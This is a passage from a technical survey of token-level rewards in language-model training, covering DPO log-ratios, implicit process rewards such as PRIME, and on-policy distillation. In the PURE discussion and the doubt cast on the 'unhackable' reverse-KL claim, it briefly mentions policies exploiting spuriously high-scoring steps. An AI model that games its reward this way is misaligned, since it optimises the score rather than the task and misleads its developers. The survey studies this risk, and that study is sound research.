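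*AlignDistil* also makes the teacher extrapolate further where the two DPO models disagree more. Constant, strong extrapolation gave a higher win rate, 25.2 per cent, but nearly doubled the length of the answers. In a separate comparison with equal coefficients, the full-vocabulary loss converged more than twice as fast as a policy gradient with the same token rewards, and training with a single reward for the whole response was slowest. All these results come from models with about 1.5 billion parameters.

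The same experiments include a method that gives PPO the DPO model's token log-ratios as rewards. This method scored higher than ordinary PPO on Qwen2-1.5B (8.9 against 4.9 per cent) but lower on Qwen2.5-1.5B (16.5 against 18.1 per cent), so denser rewards alone evidently don't guarantee a better model. The full-vocabulary loss beat both methods on both models.

### Token scores that shift during training

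Zhao and colleagues measured how much the choice of checkpoint matters when token log-ratios are used as credit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tracked the tokens of 200 fixed samples over 15 checkpoints. Of the tokens with the largest implicit rewards in absolute value early in training, only 56 per cent were still in that group late in training. The ranking settled gradually, so early and late checkpoints rank tokens rather differently. The study had no independent labels of token importance, so it could not test whether the later rankings were more accurate.

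*Se-DPO* multiplies each token's implicit reward by a weight $c_t$, recomputed at every step, before adding the rewards up in the DPO loss. A small network computes the weight from the size of the token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model at that position. The log-ratio tends to be noisier where this entropy is high. The paper shows that, for independent noise, the weights that minimise the variance of the margin are proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of its noise. The method scales the weights to average 1 over each response, and uses plain DPO for the first 4 per cent of training, when all log-ratios are still close to zero.

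The team also tracked these learned weights in a separate run. Only 33.6 per cent of the tokens in the top fifth at the start were also in it at the end, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

On Llama-3-8B, *Se-DPO* raised the uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.8 to 50.6 per cent, and the length-corrected rate from 38.2 to 47.4 per cent. Freezing the weights after the initial phase gave an uncorrected win rate of only 41.2 per cent, which supports updating them. But the score on MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers out of ten, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a second run with different preference labels, it fell from 8.0 to 7.4, and the model scored above 9 for writing and below 5 for reasoning, coding and mathematics.

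The weights also remove the cancellation that made DPO independent of how the reward is divided among tokens. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5 on the two tokens of AC, the division (0, 2) gives a total of 3 and (1, 1) gives 2, although both total 2 without weights. The normalising constants generally do not cancel between the two responses either, because each position's constant depends on the tokens before it, and those tokens differ once the responses diverge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their loss as an approximation. They use the plain log-ratio to divide the reward before weighting because anyone with the two models can compute it, and they justify the choice by the benchmark gains.

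## Process rewards taken from a second model's ratio

The implicit reward in DPO comes from the model that developers want to improve. Other methods train a separate model only to score answers, and use its log-ratio against the reference as the policy's reward for each token. The policy $\pi$ writes the answers. The scorer $\pi_\phi$ learns from labels that mark finished answers as right or wrong. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen, and is usually the model from which the other two started. The symbol $\ell^{\phi}_t$ denotes the log-ratio at token $t$ with the scorer in place of the policy.

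A process reward scores each step of a solution, so it should help locate the step that went wrong. Step labels take a lot of work or compute to produce. Math-Shepherd, a widely used automatic method, labels a step by sampling several continuations from it and checking how many reach the correct answer. A 10-step solution with 8 continuations per step requires 80 continuations. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this sampling by training on outcomes alone to obtain a process reward.

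### Training the scorer on outcomes

Yuan and colleagues define the reward of a whole answer as $r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \ell^{\phi}_t$ and fit it to the outcome $o$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -o \log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y)) - (1-o)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r_\phi(x,y))\big).$$

DPO applies the same sigmoid to the difference between two answers' rewards. The cross-entropy version needs only one answer per prompt, so it can also use prompts where every sampled answer was wrong. After training, the reward of a step is β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

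They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a scorer on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, with β at 0.05. To test it, they had a generator write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem and kept the one whose worst step had the highest reward. Accuracy averaged over three generators was 48.4 per cent with the cross-entropy loss and 50.4 per cent with the DPO loss. Math-Shepherd reached 47.8 per cent on the same data and needed 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy scorer. A single answer from each generator averaged 39.1 per cent. Choosing by the untrained Llama model's plain log-likelihoods gave 45.8 per cent, so more than half of the gain over a single answer required no scorer training.

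As in the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, a model trained to score solutions well can be bad at producing them. When the scorers solved the problems themselves, accuracy fell from the original Llama's 45.2 per cent to 28.6 per cent with the cross-entropy loss and 25.8 per cent with the DPO loss, so the method needs a separate policy.

### What the running sum equals

Yuan and colleagues justify the step rewards with a proposition about the running sum of scaled log-ratios. For any prefix $y_{\le t}$,

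$$\beta \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell^{\phi}_s = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The proof starts from the definition of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ as the scorer's probability for the whole answer divided by the reference's. This ratio splits into a factor for the first $t$ tokens, which are fixed, and a factor for the continuation. In the average, the reference's probability for each continuation cancels the denominator of the second factor, leaving the sum of the scorer's probabilities over all continuations, which is 1. The average therefore equals the first factor, and β times its logarithm is the running sum.

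The proof assumes that both models generate text token by token and that the reference assigns nonzero probability to any text the scorer can generate. It assumes nothing about training, so the identity holds for any two such models, even if the scorer is untrained. The reward on the right-hand side is the scorer's own reward, which may not match whether the answer is correct.

The earlier two-token example shows what kind of average this is. With β at 0.5, suppose the scorer has learned rewards of 1.036 for AC, −0.964 for AD and 0.036 for any answer that begins with B. The reference writes C after A 10 per cent of the time. The running sum after A is then

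$$0.5 \log\big(0.1\, e^{1.036/0.5} + 0.9\, e^{-0.964/0.5}\big) = -0.039.$$

The plain average over the reference's continuations is −0.764, and the best continuation scores 1.036. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running sum lies between those two values. For a fixed reward, it approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks.

Suppose the policy has learned to write C after A 90 per cent of the time. Its average reward is then 0.836 after A and 0.036 after B. The scorer still gives the token A a reward of −0.039, less than it gives B, because the running sum depends on the reference's likely continuations. The identity doesn't hold for continuations sampled from the policy, because their probabilities don't cancel the denominators. One way to reduce the difference between the policy's continuations and the reference's is to use a recent copy of the policy as the reference,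 as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) does for agents that act over many steps.

The identity also caps the average reward. Before the first token the running sum is zero, so $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ must average 1 over the reference's answers to each prompt. If half of those answers are correct, the correct ones can have an average reward of at most β log 2. For β = 0.05 this is 0.035, and the sigmoid of 0.035 is only 0.509. The scorer may exceed this limit on answers it has memorised, but not on average over fresh ones. It can separate right from wrong only by making the wrong answers much less likely, so $\sigma(r_\phi)$ is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct.

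### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these rewards to train a policy. In their method, PRIME, the policy, scorer and reference all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, and a verifier grades them by comparing final answers or running test cases.
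2. The program discards prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The scorer and the reference process the remaining answers, which gives each token a reward of $\beta \ell^{\phi}_t$.
4. The scorer takes a cross-entropy step on the same graded answers.
5. The policy takes a PPO step.

Step 4 uses only grades that the trainer has already collected, so the scorer can keep up with the policy at little extra cost. The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ combines the two rewards:

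$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i} \gamma^{s-t}\big(\beta \ell^{\phi}_{i,s} - b_i\big) + \big(o_i - \bar{o}_{-i}\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, $b_i$ is the average token reward in the other answers to the prompt, and $\bar{o}_{-i}$ is their average grade. Cui and colleagues compute the two returns separately because mixing the raw values can make training numerically unstable.

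Without discounting, the way a process reward is split between tokens changes the noise in the update. Apart from the effects of PPO's clipping, the expected update is the same as if the whole $r_\phi$ were given after the last token. Suppose four tokens have rewards of 0.02, −0.03, 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.04. Their returns are 0.04, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04. Each return is the total minus the sum of the rewards before it, and that sum acts as a baseline. PRIME's expected update still differs from training on outcomes alone, because $r_\phi$ is a second, learned score and because subtracting $b_i$ from every token's reward makes the total depend on the answer's length.

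Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and tested it on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. Fine-tuning alone gave an average of 28.8 per cent. After 240 steps of reinforcement learning, PRIME averaged 41.0 per cent, and the same algorithm using only the verifier's grades averaged 36.9 per cent. PRIME also reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 2.5 times fewer steps, as would be expected of a good baseline. The test scores moved unevenly, from 36.8 per cent at step 80 to 36.5 at step 160, so the size of the gap depends somewhat on where the comparison stops. After 592 steps PRIME averaged 43.9 per cent. According to the abstract, the final model surpasses Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on all seven benchmarks with a tenth of its data, but in the main results it scores lower on MATH-500, at 79.2 against 79.8 per cent.

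The online update made a clear difference. The best scorer started as a copy of the fine-tuned model and learned during the run. Scorers that Cui and colleagues had trained beforehand on additional answers did worse, whether or not they kept learning.

A later comparison is less favourable to PRIME. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran PRIME and GRPO on four small models and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. PRIME scored higher than GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B (15.2 against 14.5 per cent) and Qwen3-8B (34.4 against 33.5), but lower on the Llama models with 1 billion parameters (3.9 against 4.2) and 3 billion (9.2 against 9.8).

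### Whether single-token values can be trusted

The cross-entropy loss constrains only the total log-ratio of each answer in the training data. By the proposition, the running sum at a prefix depends on the scorer's reward for every continuation the reference model could generate, and almost none of those have labels. A token's value therefore depends on how well the scorer generalises to answers outside its training data.

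Gao and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. The outcome-trained scorer reached an F1, which combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors, of 25.4 on Qwen3-0.6B and 42.2 on Qwen3-8B. They then trained a scorer on every prefix. For each position $t$, the loss compares the average scaled log-ratio so far, $\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{s \le t} \ell^{\phi}_s$, with the final outcome of that answer. Over many answers, these labels reflect how often the policy that wrote the answers succeeds from such a prefix, although a correct outcome does not prove that each prefix was sound. Training on prefixes raised F1 to 39.1 on the 0.6B model and 45.6 on the 8B model.

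The proposition holds exactly for any two language models, so it is no evidence that a token's value is correct. Both scorers satisfy it, yet on the smaller model they differ by almost 14 points at finding errors. Part of the difference may be due to formatting, since the training solutions had tagged steps and the ProcessBench solutions did not. When choosing among whole solutions in the familiar format, the two scorers were nearly equal on the 8-billion-parameter model, at 46.7 and 46.8 per cent. The prefix-trained scorer also produced better policies. With GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, average accuracy was 16.3 per cent using the prefix-trained scorer, 13.3 using the outcome-trained scorer and 14.5 using the verifier alone.

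Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, studied how the rewards change during training. Their models hold conversations with a simulated user, for example to tutor a student who reveals a mathematics problem bit by bit. The scorer learns from the result of the whole conversation. At each training step, the team ranked the tokens, and separately the turns, by reward and compared each ranking with the average rewards over the last 70 steps. The turn ranking settled early, much sooner than the token ranking. In one conversation, the turn that resolved an ambiguity ranked first from step 20 on, but the rewards of words such as "with" and "please" kept changing.

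This test compares the scorer only with its own later values, so a stable ranking may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues also report that the turn rewards agree with human judgement. Summing over tokens averages out independent noise but does not remove errors in the same direction. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method motivated by this problem. Its developers argue that summing imperfect process rewards amplifies their errors and lets the policy exploit steps with spuriously high scores.

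Wang and colleagues therefore give the policy one reward per turn, the sum of that turn's scaled log-ratios. With GRPO or a leave-one-out baseline, each turn gets credit only for its own reward, not for those of later turns. How the reward is divided between turns then affects the expected update, unlike how it is divided between tokens in undiscounted PRIME.

The scale of these sums also drifted during training, even on fixed conversations. A normalised version uses a softmax of the sums to divide the real outcome among the turns. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, three turns with sums of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 get 70.5, 3.5 and 26 per cent of the outcome. The scorer then affects only how the reward is shared and cannot increase the total. But if a conversation has an outcome of zero, all its turns get zero, so the scorer cannot identify the turn that caused the failure. Across tutoring, document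 writing and medical advice, the turn-level methods did better than outcome rewards alone and better than token-level rewards from the same kind of scorer.

### Rewards from two checkpoints of fine-tuning

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) computes token rewards without outcome labels. The scorer is a model after supervised fine-tuning, and the reference is a checkpoint from halfway through the same run. Each token's reward is the difference between its log-likelihoods under the two models, which measures how much the second half of fine-tuning changed that token's log-likelihood.

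The argument for treating this ratio as a reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make an expert's behaviour optimal. Li and colleagues show that, under a mild choice of regulariser, the fine-tuning loss is a special case of such a method. The log-likelihood of a token under the fine-tuned model then equals a task reward plus a shaping term, so it has the same optimal policy as the task reward. But log-likelihoods are never positive, so a policy that maximises their sum learns to stop early. Subtracting the checkpoint's log-likelihood removes this bias towards short answers.

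In one example, the team changed a step in a correct overtime calculation from 5 × 1.2 × 10 to 5 × 2.2 × 10. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens stayed similar. For training, the team used 100,000 prompts with demonstrations and four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The resulting policies did better than the fine-tuned models on four tests of instruction following. A comparison method gave the same total reward, but only at the end of each answer. Its expected gradient is the same by the baseline argument above, so any difference between the two methods must come from noise, clipping or normalisation.

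Li and colleagues also prove that a gain of $m$ in this reward raises the true reward by at least $m - 2H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the length of the answer and $\epsilon$ is the largest error on any token. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the subtracted term is 10, so the guarantee is weak for long answers. If a KL penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{half}})^{1/\lambda}$, where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is the checkpoint. The reward therefore moves the policy further in the direction of fine-tuning, whether or not that improves the answers.

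### One token after the answer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, avoid the sum over tokens altogether. They want a policy that can judge its own answers when no verifier is available. The size of the implicit reward of a whole answer grows with its length, and wrong solutions tend to be longer than correct ones, so they consider it unreliable for this purpose. LaSeR instead uses the log-ratio of a single token $z$ immediately after the end of the answer:

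$$r_s = \beta_v \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y)}.$$

The token $z$ is a special token that the model otherwise never uses. During reinforcement learning, an extra loss term trains the policy to minimize the squared difference between $r_s$ and the verifier's grade.

The derivation treats judging as a separate task with a one-token answer and applies the formula for the optimal policy to it. The normalising constant $Z$ prevents the implicit reward of a whole answer from matching its true reward, but it has almost no effect in this task. The reference model gives $z$ a probability below $e^{-20}$, so $Z$ is 1 plus at most about $e^{-20} \times e^{1/\beta_v}$. If $\beta_v$ is 0.1, the added term is at most about 0.00005. To give a correct answer a score of 1, the policy only has to raise the probability of $z$ to about $e^{-10}$, so it still almost never writes the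 token.

Yang and colleagues found that the reference's log-likelihood of $z$ is almost the same for all problems and answers, so they replaced it with a constant. The score therefore no longer compares two models. It is read from one entry of the policy's output, which requires at most one more token. It can rank finished solutions or weight their votes, but it does not show which step of an answer was wrong.

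### Training the policy's own ratio to match the outcome

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, remove the separate scorer and use the policy's own log-ratio $\ell_t$ as token credit. They subtract its average at each position, which is the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, $\mathrm{KL}_t$. For an optimal policy, the result, $A_t = \beta(\ell_t - \mathrm{KL}_t)$, is the advantage of the token. A policy in training is not optimal, so a loss pulls the sum of these values towards the outcome:

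$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_t A_t - (R - \bar{R})\Big]^2,$$

where $R$ is the grade of the answer and $\bar{R}$ the average grade for the same prompt. A stop-gradient on $\mathrm{KL}_t$ prevents the policy from lowering the loss by changing the average instead of the log-ratios of the tokens it wrote.

Gradient descent on this loss is close to a method described earlier. Each step raises the log-probability of every token in the answer in proportion to $R - \bar{R} - \sum_t A_t$. Over fresh samples, the log-ratios of later tokens average to their KL terms, which the subtraction cancels. The expected update is therefore a policy gradient on the outcome in which each token is penalized only for its own log-ratio.

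VIMPO also adds a PPO update that contains no grade and uses $A_t$, normalised over the batch, as the advantage. This update raises the probability of tokens that are already more likely under the policy than under the reference, so on average it moves the policy away from the reference. In the example with trained probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it makes A even more likely. It amplifies changes that the first loss has made, which helps if those changes were good. The ablation is consistent with this explanation, since training accuracy rose faster with the PPO update but the divergence from the reference also became much larger.

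Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 54,000 mathematics problems. The average accuracy over four benchmarks was 39.5 per cent with VIMPO and 37.4 per cent with GRPO. When they flipped a quarter of the grades at random, accuracy after 200 steps was 35.9 per cent with VIMPO and 32.2 per cent with GRPO. They suggest that VIMPO is less affected by wrong grades because the PPO update does not use them directly. They ran each method with only one random seed, so VIMPO's two-point lead with correct grades could be partly chance.

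## On-policy distillation: the ratio to a teacher as the advantage

PRIME and similar methods train a scorer on graded answers to produce token rewards. On-policy distillation needs neither grades nor a specially trained scorer. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher, which is an already trained and usually stronger model, computes the log-likelihood of each token in it. The advantage of each token is the teacher's log-likelihood minus the student's. With the teacher as the reference model, this is the negative of the log-ratio, $A_t = -\ell_t$.

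Thinking Machines Lab's blog post *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) popularised this version. Zhang's *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) traces it to two methods from 2023. Generalised knowledge distillation trained the student on its own outputs, including its mistakes, instead of on fixed texts. MiniLLM wrote the reverse KL over whole responses as a policy-gradient objective and added ways to stabilise its noisy updates.

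Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a context it never saw in training, and the errors compound. Reinforcement learning trains on the student's own text but usually gives only one score per answer. On-policy distillation also trains on the student's own text, but scores every token.

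### The algorithm

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the program stores the log-likelihood of each sampled token.
2. The teacher reads each answer in one forward pass, which gives its log-likelihoods for the same tokens.
3. The program subtracts the student's values from the teacher's and uses the differences as advantages.
4. The student takes an ordinary policy-gradient step.

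With the scoring function from the first section, the advantage takes two lines:

```python
ell = token_scores(student, ids) - token_scores(teacher, ids)
advantage = -(ell * is_response[:, 1:]).detach()
```

The post's code calls this difference `reverse_kl`, although for a single token it is only a log-ratio and can be negative. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the variant with PPO's clipping, where the student's log-probability comes from the copy of the student that sampled the answer.

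The smaller student samples all the answers, and the teacher only scores their tokens, which is much faster than generating them. A token's score doesn't depend on how the answer ends, so training can also use unfinished answers.

### From anchor to target

Software for KL-regularised reinforcement learning already computes the log-ratio to a frozen reference model and subtracts it from the reward. Thinking Machines Lab therefore describes its method as a one-line change that loads the teacher in place of the reference model. The task reward is then zero, so the reward consists only of the log-ratio penalty.

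*A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* (Li, Li and Liu, 2025) points out that the objective is mathematically the same as in RLHF, but the reference is now a target for the student to match instead of an anchor that keeps it near its starting point. If the reference were the student's own starting point and there were no task reward, the model would be optimal before training began. With a teacher as the reference, the log-ratios start away from zero, and the only purpose of training is to reduce them. There is no reward to balance against the KL term, so the coefficient β only scales the updates. Errors in the gradient also matter more because the KL term is the whole training signal, which is why the 70-billion-to-8-billion distillation test showed such clear differences between the estimators.

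The original model, which RLHF uses to limit drift during training, can also serve as a teacher afterwards to help recover abilities lost in fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score on IF-eval, a test of instruction following, fell from 85 to 79 per cent. The team then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model on general chat prompts. The IF-eval score recovered to 83 per cent, and the document score rose to 41 per cent.

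### A reward and an entropy bonus

The advantage has two terms with different roles. Averaged over the student's samples at one position, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A_t] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}] + H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi]$ is the entropy of the student's next-token distribution. The teacher's log-likelihood acts as the reward. It depends only on the text, like the score from a reward model. The student's own term is an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over several tokens.

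In the three-token example, the student gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The student's average reward is −0.887 and its entropy is 0.802, which add up to −0.085. If only the reward counted, the best student would always write A, the teacher's most probable token, for an average of −0.693. Adding the entropy bonus leaves that student at −0.693, because its entropy is zero, but raises a student that copies the teacher's probabilities from −1.030 to 0, the highest possible value.

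The bonus must have a weight of exactly 1. At half that weight, the best probabilities would be 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, which are the teacher's probabilities sharpened to a temperature of 0.5.

An April 2026 note by Liu, Jiang and Fu describes on-policy distillation as a special case of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. Calling the whole difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities a reward is misleading, because the student's term changes during training, as the penalty in RLHF does.

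### What a negative score means

The average advantage is minus the reverse KL, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. A negative advantage therefore doesn't mean that a token is bad. In the example, the advantages of A, B and C are −0.336, 0.405 and 0.693. A's advantage is negative even though A is the most likely token under the teacher, because the student gives it an even higher probability than the teacher does.

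Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that most sampled tokens had negative scores at the start of a run on mathematics problems. This is partly expected, because a student mostly samples tokens it gives high probability, and those are the tokens it is most likely to overrate.

A token with a negative score can even become more probable. Li and colleagues derive the gradient of the reverse KL with respect to the logit of a token $v$ as

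$$\pi(v)\,\big(\ell(v) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Gradient descent raises a token's logit if the token's log-ratio is below the average log-ratio, whether that log-ratio is positive or negative. Suppose the teacher's probabilities were 0.5, 0.19 and 0.31. B would then have an advantage of −0.051, but the average would be −0.133, so the expected update makes B more probable. The update takes probability mainly from A, and some of it goes to B. Subtracting the average as a baseline would put the neutral point at zero, but computing the average requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so the sampled-token version omits the baseline.

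### Accuracy and cost

Thinking Machines Lab tested the method on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The lab first trained the student, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 400,000 prompts with answers from another reasoning model, which brought its score to 60 per cent. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four samples each.

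The post estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than reaching 70 per cent with further ordinary distillation would have. The team extrapolated the result for ordinary distillation by assuming that accuracy would keep rising with the logarithm of the number of prompts, reaching 70 per cent at about 2 million. The estimate of 9 assumes that the teacher's answers already exist, and the estimate of 30 includes the compute needed to generate them. Both estimates also assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the teacher in the experiment was Qwen3-8B, which performed slightly better.

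The saving applies only to the last ten points. Both routes begin by training the student on the first 400,000 prompts, which took more than twice as much compute as the whole distillation run. Including that training in both totals reduces the saving from a factor of 9 to about 3.

The Qwen team's own results, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes, compare the method with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point:

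| | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on both tests with a tenth of the GPU hours, but it requires a teacher that can already solve such problems. In another experiment in the post, the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's accuracy in fewer than 10 steps, and the team estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute. The experiment shows that copying a known strategy takes much less compute than finding it, but the 70 steps of reinforcement learning were still needed to produce the teacher.

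LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* describes a training run with a task reward of zero. The teacher was a Qwen3.5 model trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems concisely, and the student was the same model before that training. The student's answers shrank from about 18,600 tokens to mostly between 5,500 and 6,700, and its score on held-out problems rose from 84.6 to 89.5 per cent, compared with the teacher's 88.7 per cent. The teacher's token probabilities were therefore enough to teach the student to write shorter answers, even though this habit shows only over thousands of tokens.

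### A wrong answer without a penalty

The post by Thinking Machines Lab includes a graded answer to a question from SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. The question asks how many ice cubes are in a frying pan, and the correct answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered it correctly.

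The largest penalties fell on tokens that began the phrases that led the student astray. The final answer was wrong but received no penalty, because the score measures whether the teacher would have continued in the same way, not whether the answer is right. The teacher scores each token given everything before it, and after a page of arithmetic that ignores the melting, the wrong number is the obvious next thing to write. If both models give it a probability of 0.99, the log-ratio is zero.

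This is useful when the penalty falls on the token where the reasoning went wrong, as it did here. But the student cannot learn from the score of the final answer that it failed. The post also calls the reverse KL "unhackable", but later runs cast doubt on that claim.

### What a discount of zero ignores

Thinking Machines Lab weights each token only by its own log-ratio and leaves out the later ones, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Liu and colleagues list several equivalent forms of the exact gradient for the whole response. In one of them, the weight of a token is

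$$\ell_t + \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}_s,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_s$ is the reverse KL at position $s$. A discount of zero drops the sum, so it ignores whether a token leads to contexts in which the student and teacher disagree.

This omission is less serious in distillation than in RLHF, where the task reward and the penalty conflict and leaving out later penalties changes the optimal policy. A student that matches the teacher at every position has zero log-ratios everywhere, so both versions of the gradient are zero. If the student can copy the teacher exactly, the discount affects the path of training but not the final policy.

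The versions differ when the student can't copy the teacher. Suppose the teacher begins with A or B equally often. The student can match the teacher perfectly after B, but it is too small to do so after A, where the reverse KL never falls below 0.8. The exact objective makes the student begin with A only 31 per cent of the time, because beginning with A leads to a higher KL later. With a discount of zero, the student begins with A half the time.

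A student can't match several teachers exactly when they disagree. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that the best student under the average reverse KL gives each response a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. Suppose two teachers both begin with A or B equally often and agree on everything after B. After A, one writes C 90 per cent of the time and D 10 per cent, and the other does the reverse. The geometric means add up to 0.6 after A and 1 after B, so the best student begins with A 37.5 per cent of the time, although each teacher does so half the time. Every further disagreement after A lowers this share. Di and colleagues show that over long responses the effect can favour an incorrect beginning, so the exact gradient isn't always the one a developer would want.

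Accounting for later log-ratios would not have penalised the wrong answer about the ice cubes either. The final tokens had log-ratios close to zero, so they would have added almost no penalty to the earlier tokens.

### Bias and variance

Thinking Machines Lab concedes that a discount above zero is more correct mathematically, but found no improvement from it and chose zero for simplicity. Fu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to keep the discount at zero. Assuming that log-ratios and gradients are bounded, they derive worst-case bounds on the variance of the two gradient estimates for an answer of $T$ tokens. The token-level estimate adds up $T$ products, so its variance grows at most as $T^2$. The whole-response estimate multiplies every token's gradient by every log-ratio, which gives $T^2$ products, so its variance grows at most as $T^4$.

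These are upper limits, and the actual noise may be far lower. In a small simulated environment, Fu and colleagues found that larger discount factors generally gave noisier gradients, and with a factor of 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily towards its target. But in Tang and Munos's distillation test, including later log-ratios lowered the reverse KL faster. The best discount factor probably depends on answer length and the number of samples per update.

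A baseline reduces the noise without dropping the later terms and, as Zhang stresses, adds no bias, unlike a discount. Another method, from Li and colleagues, computes the current token's part exactly from the full vocabulary and uses samples only for the later log-ratios and any task reward. They present no experiments.

### Other scores from the same two probabilities

The stop-gradient on the advantage does no harm with the reverse KL, but Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPD+*, show that it biases the gradient for most other divergences. They consider divergences of the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(r_t)]$, where $r_t$ is again the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, and derive the advantage

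$$A_t = -f(r_t) + r_t f'(r_t).$$

A program that uses the negative divergence as its reward keeps only the first term. For the forward KL, $f(r) = r \log r$, so the tokens in the three-token example get advantages of 0.240, −0.608 and −1.386. This reward penalises C, which the student generates too rarely, and favours A, so the student moves away from the teacher. K3 fails as a reward for the same reason. The corrected advantage is $r_t$, which is 0.714, 1.5 and 2 for the three tokens and so favours C most.

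The experimental results are consistent with this. The starting model averaged 38.4 per cent on three mathematics competitions. Training with the uncorrected forward KL lowered that score, while adding the correction raised it to 46.4 per cent. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, the score collapsed without the correction and reached 48.9 per cent with it. The reverse KL reached 49.0 per cent with or without the correction, as expected, since its correction is only a constant.

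In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) keep only the sign of the log-ratio. A token gets an advantage of 1 if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if lower. Across five student-teacher pairs, this worked about as well on mathematics as using the full log-ratio. One 4-billion-parameter student scored 65.1 per cent with the sign and 64.1 per cent with the full log-ratio. They attribute this to the student encountering similar contexts repeatedly, with the sign flipping as soon as the student's probability for a token passes the teacher's.

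Training with signs still minimises a divergence. Setting $f(r) = |r - 1|$ in the formula from *OPD+* gives advantages of 1 and −1, and the divergence is then the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The result therefore shows that the KL divergence is not essential, but training still matches the student to the teacher's distribution.

Most of the useful signal appears to come from a few tokens. When Lin and colleagues gave an advantage of 1 to tokens whose teacher-minus-student difference was above 0.8, and zero to all others, they used less than 1.5 per cent of the tokens and the same student still scored 64.5 per cent. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, measured the gradients on the logits. They used K2 in the loss, which gives each token the same update as the policy gradient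 without clipping. Each token's gradient has total size $2\,|\ell_t|\,(1 - \pi(y_t))$, so it is largest where the teacher and student differ most and the student gave the token a low probability. In answers from a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 5 per cent of tokens with the largest differences accounted for 54 per cent of the total gradient size.

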